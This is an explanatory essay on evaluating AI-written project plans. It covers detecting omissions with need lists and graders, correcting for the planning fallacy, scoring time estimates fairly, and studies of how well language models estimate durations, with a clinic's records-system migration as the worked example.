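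How strictly the list is filtered matters just as much. A crude version of the method, which used about 62 unfiltered facts per consultation, flagged 98.7% of sound notes. Extending the rule beyond critical facts to moderately important ones caught 59% of omissions but flagged 36% of sound notes, because a good note leaves out many facts.

### How far to trust the result

The main comparison handicapped the eight designs by allowing them no reasoning budget and only very short answers, to match what companies spend on routine checks. With a large reasoning budget, the plain grader's result on paired notes rose from 0.570 to 0.670, about halfway to the result for the separate steps. Adding the list raised it to 0.699. Reasoning also improved the detection of added and altered content, so the gap between detecting those faults and detecting omissions did not close.

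The main figures come from one family of models, OpenAI's GPT. A Gemini model showed the same asymmetry, but one of its plain graders caught about 20% of notes with omissions at false alarm rates between 0.9% and 3.6%, which no GPT design had achieved. The claim that a plain question never gives usable results therefore holds for the models tested but may not hold for stronger ones. Gemini could not run without reasoning, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the model itself.

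The method may also have won because the researchers built the test by listing facts too. Two checks partly address this concern. A version with different prompts and a list from a different model did about as well on paired notes. A doctor also reviewed ten notes on which the separate steps and the best plain grader gave different results. Without knowing which result came from which method, the doctor agreed with the separate steps every time. But the doctor was one of the researchers, and no outside clinician has labelled the omissions.

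Both methods did worse on real notes. On 261 notes from commercial products, the separate steps flagged 51.7% of those with a confirmed omission and 22.4% of those without one. The single call flagged 85.1% and 44.2%, respectively. Some of these false alarms may be real but unconfirmed omissions, since few real notes are complete. After the researchers reset the threshold, the single call flagged 32.2% of the notes with a confirmed omission, at a false alarm rate of 5.2%. A threshold chosen on tidy test plans would probably also need to be reset before use on real ones.

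### Why a plan is harder than a note

A transcript contains everything a clinical note should include, so a reviewer can find omissions by comparing the two. The clinic manager's one-sentence request doesn't mention the old supplier's notice period, so comparing the plan with the request would not reveal that the notice period was missing.

Someone has to infer the list, so a check can miss an omission because the list leaves out the need or because the checker wrongly decides that the plan meets it. If a list covers 60% of what the plan lacks and the checker recognizes 80% of those gaps, the method finds 48% of the omissions. The list's coverage can be close to 100% for notes, but it may be low for plans, because models writing military briefs met only a third of the requirements they had to infer. A model might do better if it only had to write the list, with no word limit, but none of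 these experiments tested that.

The two failures can also coincide, because a model that left the export out of the plan is likely to leave it out again when it lists what the plan needs. A different person or model should therefore make the list, and should do so before seeing the plan. The fault trees suggest that someone who saw the plan first would give most of their attention to the four tasks in it.

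### What to show the grader

Giving the grader documents can let it find some omissions by reading instead of inferring them. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, kept the grader and its instructions the same and varied what it saw. In one case, an AI assistant looked up three passages about adding a second floor to a house, then told the user that the passages didn't give the cost. The grader approved this cautious answer all three times when it saw nothing else. When it was shown the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price per square foot.

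Three graders checked 1,100 factual claims with and without the source document. Their balanced accuracy was 0.565 to 0.587 without it, where 0.5 is chance, and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. The most expensive grader cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but without the document it was less accurate than the cheapest grader with it. Attaching the old supplier's contract will probably help the clinic more than paying for a better model.

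In an experiment on 166 answers, showing the grader the source raised the share of errors found by 32 percentage points. Spelling out what the answer had to satisfy removed 3.6 false complaints per correct answer. Showing the user's question had neither effect. The researchers worked out this breakdown afterwards, and their original prediction about it failed. A one-line request like the manager's is much like those questions, but a detailed brief contains requirements the grader needs, such as "finish before the old license expires in June."

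Giving the grader a model answer can make it less accurate when many answers are acceptable. News articles have many acceptable summaries, and when the grader was given a good one beside the article, its balanced accuracy fell from 0.769 to 0.618. It flagged correct sentences that weren't in the good summary. On questions with one right answer, providing that answer helped. A migration has many acceptable plans, so the clinic shouldn't give the grader another practice's plan to help it find omissions. Unrelated documents can also lead to false complaints. With a source from a different question, the grader made 20.9 false complaints per correct answer, compared with 12.4 with no source and 7.5 with the right one.

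Kumar and colleagues also found that giving a grader only the three sentences nearest to each claim, about 11% of the text, preserved 98% of the recall. This shortcut would be a mistake in a search for omissions. Nearly all the errors in that test were in something the answer said, so the grader had a sentence to match against the source. A program that picks out the parts of the contract that resemble the plan may well drop the clause on notice periods, because the plan contains nothing like it, so the person making the list has to read the whole contract.

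### List, then check, for the clinic

With these findings, the search could go as follows:

1. Collect the request, the old supplier's contract, the new supplier's proposal and NHS England's guide. Leave out other clinics' plans.
2. Have two readers list what the move needs, separately and without seeing the plan. One can be a model, but not the one that wrote the plan. A practice manager who has done this before is the better choice for the other.
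3. Give both readers the same prompts. What must be true on the first morning with the new system? What does each task need before it can start, and who provides it? How could it go wrong, and who would notice? What could make it late? Which decisions are still open?
4. Write one need per line, with the sentence it comes from. If no document contains it, write "inferred" and give the reason.
5. Merge the lists and remove anything a competent planner could leave out. Grade the rest 9, 5 or 2.
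6. Now open the plan. For each need, quote the words that meet it or mark it absent.
7. Report every absent 9-point need by name, however good the rest of the plan is. List the 5-point ones separately, as questions for the planner.
8. Check the plan for false statements in a separate pass.

Step 4 uses a method from Kumar and colleagues, who reduced false complaints from 3.36 to 2.88 per correct answer by numbering the source's sentences and requiring the grader to cite one for each complaint. Step 8 is included because the separate steps were designed to find something else and were poor at detecting added or altered content in the notes (0.661).

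Applied to the clinic's seven-week plan, part of the result might be:

| Need | Where it comes from | Weight | In the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the patient records | The request | 9 | "Copy the patient records" |
| Ask the old supplier for the export, five weeks ahead | The contract | 9 | Absent |
| Compare old and new records before switching over | NHS England's guide | 9 | Absent |
| Hold the switch-over until training is complete | NHS England's guide | 5 | Absent: it waits only for copying |
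| Keep spare time before the promised date | Inferred: copying may run late | 5 | Absent |

Without the contract and the guide, only the first line is certain to appear. Whether the others appear would depend on what the two readers happened to know.

The manager can safely paste the complaints into the model and ask for a better plan only if the complaints are right, so someone should strike out the doubtful ones first. When Kumar and colleagues had models revise their answers after feedback from a grader that hadn't seen the instructions, the share of instructions the models followed fell from 84% to 70%. It rose instead to 87% when the models were only told to revise, and to 90% when they were given an accurate list of faults.

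### What this would still miss

If no document mentions that the reception desk's tablet depends on the old system, and neither reader works there, the list will omit that dependency. Walking through the building with the receptionist would reveal it faster than a model could.

Sometimes everyone who does the work overlooks the same need, as both hospital teams overlooked omitted doses. A second reader with the same training won't help much, but a receptionist or the old supplier's engineer might notice what's missing.

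The method also tends to miss an omission when the missing item appears elsewhere in the plan. In 57 of the test notes, Fox and colleagues removed a fact from where it belonged, but a full restatement remained elsewhere, nearly always under another heading. The separate steps flagged none of these omissions, and the single call flagged four. Suppose the clinic's plan opened with "all staff will be trained before we switch" but kept the same table. A checker looking for the need for training would find that sentence and pass the plan, and whoever worked from the table would still switch over with untrained staff. Asking whether *the schedule* holds the switch-over until training is complete should help. Fox and colleagues suggest checking notes section by section for the same reason, but they haven't tried it.

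A plan can meet every need on the list and still fail because its parts don't fit together. For example, it might assign one nurse to train the staff and compare the records in the same week. The checker would find both tasks in the plan, but the list doesn't include a check on whether one person can do both. A two-day buffer would likewise pass as "spare time" even if it were too short. Finding these gaps requires laying the tasks out on a calendar and doing the arithmetic on their durations, as well as checking the list.

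## Comparing the plan with what happened

Suppose the clinic follows its seven-week plan and the move takes fifteen weeks. The eight-week gap doesn't reliably measure what the plan left out, because some of it may be bad luck, and a plan with serious omissions can still finish on time. To learn about omissions from an outcome, someone has to work out where the time went and whether a planner could have foreseen it.

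### Matching dates and problems

The evaluator pairs each task in the original plan with the recorded work that did the same job, whatever name it goes by. For the clinic, the result might look like this:

| Task | Planned weeks | Actual weeks | Extra duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configure the software | 1–3 | 1–3 | 0 |
| Old supplier's export | Not in plan | 4–8 | 5 |
| Copy the records | 4–6 | 9–12 | 1 |
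| Train the staff | 4–5 | 4–5 | 0 |
| Compare old and new records | Not in plan | 13–14 | 2 |
| Switch over | 7 | 15 | 0 |

The late export was part of the reason copying and the switch-over finished late, so comparing finish dates task by task would count the same delay more than once. It is better to compare durations and trace each late start to whatever the task was waiting for. The extra durations add up to the whole gap (5 + 1 + 2 = 8 weeks) because these tasks ran one after another. If two of them had run side by side, only the slower one would have delayed the finish.

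The plan doesn't include the export or the comparison of records, so both are possible omissions. It does include copying, but copying took a week longer than expected, which is the kind of delay a buffer is meant to absorb.

An early request would have saved three of the five weeks the export took, so leaving it out of the plan caused three weeks of avoidable delay. The rest of the gap arose because the promised date didn't allow enough time for the work.

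The evaluator also needs to match the recorded problems to those in the plan, and should do so by cause. If the log has entries for "copying late" and "birth dates in the wrong format", the second may explain the first, in which case they count as one problem. For each distinct cause, the evaluator notes whether the plan listed it and whether it included a response. The share of recorded problems that the plan listed is a kind of recall, like the 13 of 22 incidents that appeared on the hospital teams' lists.

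Precision is harder to score because a risk with a 20% chance of happening won't occur in about four projects out of five, yet naming it was right in all five. The evaluator can only check such a risk over many projects, by seeing whether the ones rated at 20% happen about a fifth of the time.

### The planning fallacy

Plans usually allow too little time. Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, described how scientists and writers underestimate the time a project will take even when they have missed many earlier deadlines. They named this the planning fallacy and noted that it often persists when underestimating carries a penalty, so wishful thinking can't be the whole explanation.

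One explanation for overruns is that planners take an "internal approach", working from the details of the project in front of them. A building is finished on time only if no delivery is late, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Each disturbance is unlikely, but if there are ten independent ones with a 5% chance each, the chance of at least one is about 40%. Adding a little time for delays rarely fixes this, because people stay too close to their first estimate.

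The alternative is an "external approach": ask how long such projects usually take. Kahneman and Tversky set out a five-step procedure, which might go like this for the clinic (the durations are invented):

1. **Choose a reference class.** Ten practices of similar size have changed their record systems.
2. **Find the spread of outcomes.** They took 8, 9, 10, 10, 11, 12, 13, 14, 16 and 22 weeks, an average of 12.5.
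3. **Make an intuitive estimate.** The plan says seven weeks.
4. **Judge how predictable such projects are.** On a scale from 0 (estimates have no relation to results) to 1 (perfect), suppose the answer is 0.4.
5. **Move the estimate toward the average.** 12.5 + 0.4 × (7 − 12.5) = 10.3 weeks.

Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, describes a three-step version called reference class forecasting, which places the project directly in the distribution of outcomes from similar past projects. Eight of the ten practices finished within 14 weeks, so a 14-week deadline gives the clinic an 80% chance of finishing on time. The three-point estimates for the clinic's listed tasks gave only 10.4 weeks, and they leave out the unlisted exports, checks and illnesses that past durations include.

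Choosing the reference class takes judgment, because the projects must be comparable but there must be more than a handful of them. The class also has to include projects that failed. Flyvbjerg retells Kahneman's story of a team in Israel that expected to write a school curriculum in 18 to 30 months. One member, an expert on curricula, then recalled that about 40% of similar teams had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team took eight years. A class of only finished curricula would have hidden the risk of giving up.

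Kahneman and Tversky warned that nobody had systematically evaluated their procedure. Lorko, Servátka and Zhang (2019) later tested part of it in *How to Improve the Accuracy of Project Schedules?* They asked people to estimate how long they would need to find pairs of numbers adding up to 100 in ten grids, and then had them do it. The experiment is especially relevant to omissions because the instructions didn't mention that the numbers were decimals, a detail that made the work much slower than it sounded.

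| | No history | Told the earlier average |
|---|---|---|
| Mean estimate (seconds) | 601 | 798 |
| Mean actual time (seconds) | 1,093 | 914 |
| Mean absolute error (seconds) | 725 | 275 |

The second group had learned only that earlier participants took 18 minutes and 13 seconds on average. That number made up for most of an omission without showing what had been omitted. A reference class can likewise show that a plan is missing time, but not that the missing time belongs to the old supplier.

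In another experiment, Lorko and colleagues gave people a fuller description of the task instead. The estimates were right on average because large errors in both directions canceled out, but individual estimates were no more accurate. An evaluator should therefore report both the average signed error, which shows bias, and the average absolute error.

A schedule can be too short because of optimism or because someone understated it on purpose. Flyvbjerg reports that rail projects cost 44.7% more than forecast on average, with no improvement over 70 years, and argues that honest mistakes would have become smaller in that time. Some forecasters deliberately understate costs to get a project approved. A software supplier might similarly quote seven weeks to win the clinic's contract, and a model that copies the figure from the supplier's proposal repeats the bias.

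It is also unclear whether a model should be expected to underestimate or overestimate how long a plan will take. People tend to underestimate the time their own work will take, which is known as the planning fallacy, while outside observers tend to overestimate it. A model planning a clinic's move is closer to an observer, but its training text includes many optimistic plans.

### Error measures that reward optimism

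Software researchers have long scored estimates by average relative error:

relative error = |actual − estimate| / actual

Scoring estimates by their average error as a fraction of the actual time favors planners who assume that everything will go well. Suppose a task takes either 4 or 12 weeks, with equal chance. An estimate of 4 weeks is exactly right half the time and off by 8/12 the other half, for an average error of 0.33. An estimate of 8 weeks is off by 4/4 or 4/12, for an average of 0.67.

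This happens because the measure divides the error by the actual duration, which limits the error of an underestimate to 100% but sets no limit for an overestimate. An estimate of zero weeks scores 1.00 here, the same as an estimate of 12. A model selected or trained on this measure would learn to leave out contingency time. *Agile Software Effort Estimation using Regression Techniques* (2025) still uses the measure to rank its method against other published ones.

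Average absolute error is fairer but no help in this example, since every estimate from 4 to 12 weeks is off by an average of 4. For a date that the clinic means to keep, the better measure is quantile loss. For an estimate that should hold 80% of the time, it works like this:

- each week the work runs past the estimate costs 0.8
- each week the work finishes before the estimate costs 0.2

The 80% comes from the ratio of those penalties. Lengthening the estimate by a week adds 0.2 to the loss if the estimate was already long enough, and subtracts 0.8 if it was too short. The two balance when the estimate is long enough 80% of the time, so a planner gets the lowest average loss by giving the date they honestly believe they have an 80% chance of meeting.

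| Estimate | Average relative error | Average absolute error | Quantile loss at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 0.33 | 4 | 3.2 |
| 8 weeks | 0.67 | 4 | 2.0 |
| 12 weeks | 1.00 | 4 | 0.8 |

The first and last columns rank the three estimates in opposite orders because they measure different things, so the request has to specify which measure the planner should use. If the manager asks "How long will this take?", a model could reasonably give the most likely duration, and it would be unfair to score that as a promise.

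### Coverage

A planner can also give a range, such as "between 8 and 14 weeks, with 80% confidence" in the clinic's plan. If the planner writes many such ranges, about 80% of them should contain the actual duration. The share that do is called coverage.

Coverage alone is easy to game, because a range like "between 1 and 100 weeks" is nearly always right. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether AI agents know how much budget they still need, therefore scores ranges on both coverage and tightness. A range that contains the true value scores 1 minus the ratio of its width to that value, with a minimum of 0. A range that misses the true value scores 0. If the work needs 8 more weeks, a range of 6 to 10 weeks scores 1 − 4/8 = 0.5, and a range of 1 to 20 weeks scores 0.

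This formula has a fault much like that of relative error. For the task that takes 4 or 12 weeks, the range "4 to 12" is always right, but it scores 0 or 0.33, an average of 0.17. The range "4 to 4" is wrong half the time, yet it averages 0.5, about three times as high. Scoring a range by the sum of the quantile losses at its two ends avoids this. For an 80% range, the lower end should be a 10% estimate and the upper end a 90% estimate. The average loss is then 0.8 for "4 to 12" and 4.0 for "4 to 4".

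### Models timing their own work

In most of the recent experiments on models and time, researchers ask an agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) about its own work. For *AgentTime* (October 2026), Ofengenden and Andriushchenko had three agents forecast how many minutes they would need for each of 222 tasks, such as fixing code or editing slides. The agents then did each task in a separate run with no time limit.

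| Agent | Forecasts that were too high | Typical error | Median forecast | Median runtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 3.8 times | 15 minutes | 6 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66% | 2.9 times | 15 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Fable 5.1 | 63% | 2.6 times | 15 minutes | 13 minutes |

The typical error counts forecasts of double and half the actual time as equally wrong, so it doesn't favor short forecasts. All three estimates for the 4-or-12-week task would have the same typical error, 1.7. Each agent did each task without a limit only once, so some of the error is ordinary variation between runs.

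Older models made the same kind of mistake on much shorter tasks. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, found that GPT-5's median forecast was about six times too long and GPT-4o's was nearly four times too long, but two smaller open models tended to underestimate. GPT-5 also seemed to judge time by how hard a task sounded. In eleven pairs where the harder-sounding task was quicker, it correctly picked the longer task only twice.

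Lin and colleagues got the opposite result in June 2026. They tested five models on box-pushing puzzles, search questions, software repairs and a simulated warehouse. In all 20 combinations of model and task, the models underestimated what they still needed more often than they overestimated it.

The two designs differ in nearly every respect:

| | Ofengenden and Andriushchenko | Lin and colleagues |
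|---|---|---|
| What the agent estimates | Minutes for the whole task | Tokens (pieces of text), money, simulated weeks or storage still needed |
| When it estimates | Before starting | At each step of a recorded run |
| Form of the answer | One number | A range, or "impossible" |
| What the answer is checked against | A separate run | The rest of the same run |
| Usual direction of error | Too high | Too low |

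The unit of the estimate, time or tokens, seems a better explanation than when the model was asked. Timing probably isn't the explanation, because Lin and colleagues also collected single estimates at the start of the puzzles and search questions, and those were too low as well. Models are trained on many statements about how long people take to do things, and Garikaparthi suggests that they give human-sized durations for work they finish in seconds. People don't write about how many tokens a puzzle takes, so models have no inflated human figure to copy. Neither team tested this explanation.

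Lin and colleagues' other results depend less on the unit. Without training, the models' ranges contained the true value 0% to 50% of the time, depending on the model and the task. On runs that later failed, the models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. With training, a small model's ranges contained the true value more often, reaching 47% on the puzzles and, in a further experiment, 78.5% for warehouse costs. The skill seems task-specific, since models trained on one task kept only 17% to 36% of their score on another.

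Neither experiment tests plans for human projects. An agent editing slides doesn't have to wait five weeks for another company or plan around anyone's vacation. Agents also estimate time differently for humans than for themselves. In *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware*, an earlier post on the AgentTime project, two agents estimated that a human expert would need three to four times as long as they would. For rebuilding one large piece of software, Fable 5 estimated 480 minutes for itself and 240,000 for a human, or about two years of full-time work. A model's tendency to overestimate its own runtime is therefore weak evidence of how long it would allow for a clinic's staff training.

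### Models timing human work

The closest evidence on human work comes from Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025). It used 1,000 tasks from open-source software projects that had recorded both the developers' time estimates and the time they spent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 saw only the title and description of each task.

Claude's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with actual times, which is close to the developers' 0.50 given how much more the developers knew. Claude did clearly worse on a correlation that also reflects the size of the differences (0.46 against 0.67), because it overestimated short tasks and underestimated long ones. Giving Claude ten worked examples barely helped.

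This pattern of errors is bad for a schedule because the long tasks usually determine the finish date. A plan could give generous times to a dozen small jobs and still set a finish date that is far too early. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is now an old model, and newer ones may compress their estimates less. But Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, found the same compression when GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro estimated how long software repairs would take people. On hacking challenges, the two models ordered the tasks well but consistently overestimated the times. *BRIDGE* compared those estimates with the time taken by the first team to solve each challenge, which is a demanding standard for an estimate of expert time.

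Many other studies don't compare estimates with how long the work actually took. In *Software task estimation using LLMs is fake research*, Derek Jones (2026) objects that researchers often train models on human estimates and then score them by how closely they match human estimates. By his figures, for tasks of a few hours, a third of human estimates are accurate, two thirds are within a factor of two, and 95% are within a factor of four. A model that matched the estimates perfectly would reproduce their errors.

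METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used a model to estimate how long software work would have taken without AI. METR, which evaluates AI systems, checked the model against 34 human estimates and found a correlation of 0.83. It compared this favorably with the correlations of 0.46 for Claude and 0.67 for developers in Anthropic's study, although those measure agreement with recorded times rather than with human estimates. METR's model could also see the finished code. For both reasons, the 0.83 doesn't show that the model predicts durations better than developers do. METR says that the validation is limited and that its model usually gave longer times than the people did.

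Çalıklı and Alhamed (2025), in *Impact of Request Formats on Effort Estimation*, found that three older models gave lower estimates when asked how much work fits into a set number of hours than when asked how long the work would take. In the original experiment with software professionals, the corresponding change lowered the median estimate from 220 hours to 85. Nobody did the work, so we can't know which wording produced the better estimates. The difference is still a reason to ask every model for its plan in the same words, and to avoid asking "Can we do this in seven weeks?"

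Jones says good training data would need a description of the task, the program's code before the change, the actual time, and the skills of the people who did the work. He identifies four public collections, none of which has all of these. Two, with about 10,000 and 62,000 tasks, have the description and the actual time. The other two, with about 37,000 and 23,000 tasks, have descriptions and retrievable code but only a handful of actual times.

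His criticism is stronger against studies that treat estimates as the correct answers than against using models at all. Testing a model takes far less data than training one, and Anthropic's thousand tasks were enough to show a clear pattern. But results from one organization may not apply to another, as *When Does Combining Software-Effort Estimates Help?* (2026) points out.

Good records exist outside software too. *Development and Evaluation of an Operative Case Length Prediction Model* draws on 55,495 operations at one American hospital. A statistical model trained on the earlier operations predicted the length of the later ones with an average error of 39.6 minutes, compared with 51.8 for the hospital's existing system. This was not a language model, and it predicted the length of single operations rather than whole plans. Most planners also don't have a reference class that large.

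All of these studies time single tasks. No published study seems to collect AI-written plans for real human projects and compare their dates, dependencies and risks with what happened. Adding up task estimates wouldn't provide that comparison, because most of these records count hours worked and a schedule needs elapsed time. The old supplier may spend two hours on the clinic's export but take five weeks to get to it.

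### From a late finish to an omission

Even with perfect records, the outcome of one project is weak evidence of how good its plan was. By the three-point calculation, the clinic's seven-week plan had about an 11% chance of finishing on time. If the clinic did finish on time, it was lucky, and the plan still had omissions. A plan that correctly gives its finish date an 80% chance will still finish late one time in five.

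The remedy is to judge planners over many projects. A planner whose 80% dates are well calibrated would meet 12 or fewer of 20 only about 3% of the time, so a result that poor would be good evidence of overconfidence. The projects have to be reasonably independent, though, because 20 clinics waiting for the same overloaded supplier provide evidence about only one supplier.

An unused buffer is misleading in the same way. If the clinic had added 3.4 weeks and finished in seven, the manager might have called the extra time wasted, even though it protected against delays that could have happened. Quantile loss scores buffers fairly over many projects because it gives a small penalty for each unused week and a much larger one for each week late.

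Using a buffer doesn't prove it was needed either, because work expands to fill the time available. Lorko and colleagues note that staff who notice spare time can use it up, which hides the overestimate. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko saw something similar when they told agents how long to work. In 158 GPT-6 Astra runs with readable transcripts, the agent went idle after appearing to finish in 14 and re-checked earlier work in 74. Some of the re-checking may have been useful. But the longest time limit was typically 16 times the shortest, and nearly two thirds of tasks got the same score under both.

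To guard against this, the evaluator can record both when each task first met its finishing condition and when someone declared it done. The manager can also hold the contingency time separately and release it only for a stated reason. Giving similar projects different deadlines would show the effect more directly, though few organizations would agree to it.

Plans also change while people carry them out. If a receptionist asks about the export in week 1 and the manager adds it to the plan, the clinic may finish close to its planned date, and the original plan will look better than it was. The evaluator should lock a dated copy of the plan before work starts and log every later change with its reason. A task that someone had to add is a possible omission even if the project finished on time, unless the need for it arose after the plan was written.

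Problem logs omit minor failures as well as the precautions that worked, because staff record a failure that stopped work but forget one they fixed in ten minutes. Emails, supplier tickets and meeting notes fill some of these gaps, as do short weekly interviews held before people's memories fade. The interviewer should ask about near misses and about checks that caught something. If two people compile the list of problems separately, they can use the overlap between their lists to estimate how many problems they both missed.

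Hindsight is harder to correct for, because once the old supplier has held up the move for five weeks, the notice period looks like something anyone would have checked. Reviewers who judge whether a planner should have foreseen the problem must therefore not know the outcome. They see the request, the plan and the documents that existed on the start date, along with ten possible problems, five from this project and five from moves at other clinics. They then say which of the ten a competent planner would have covered. If they pick the export, its omission counts against the plan. Problems they pass over, such as the trainer's illness, are ones the buffer should have absorbed.

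The comparison is also harder to interpret if the clinic follows its own plan instead of the model's, because the actual timeline then reflects what the clinic did. Suppose the model's plan included an early request for the export and had a 12-week timeline, but the clinic made the request late and took 15 weeks. The model's date was wrong for the project that took place, but its plan may have been better than the clinic's. This comparison tests how well the model forecasts. Testing whether its plans improve results would require randomly assigning many clinics to follow different kinds of plan.

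Finally, a model's training data may include the outcome of a past project. A published paper describes the Ontario clinic's move, which took 25 months from commitment to completion. If a model plans that move and allows about two years, the estimate may come from good planning or from the paper. Anthropic's test has a mild version of this problem, because its tasks came from open-source projects whose records may have been in Claude's training data.

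Changing the names helps a little, but an eleven-physician practice in Ontario is easy to recognize. Private records are safer, as are projects that finished after the model's training data ends. The surgery study set a good example by testing on later operations and basing its predictions only on what the hospital knew at least a day beforehand. With language models, the cutoff moves at every release, so finished projects that make a fair test this year may be useless for next year's models. The most reliable approach is to collect and seal the models' plans before the work starts, then compare them with what happened after it ends.
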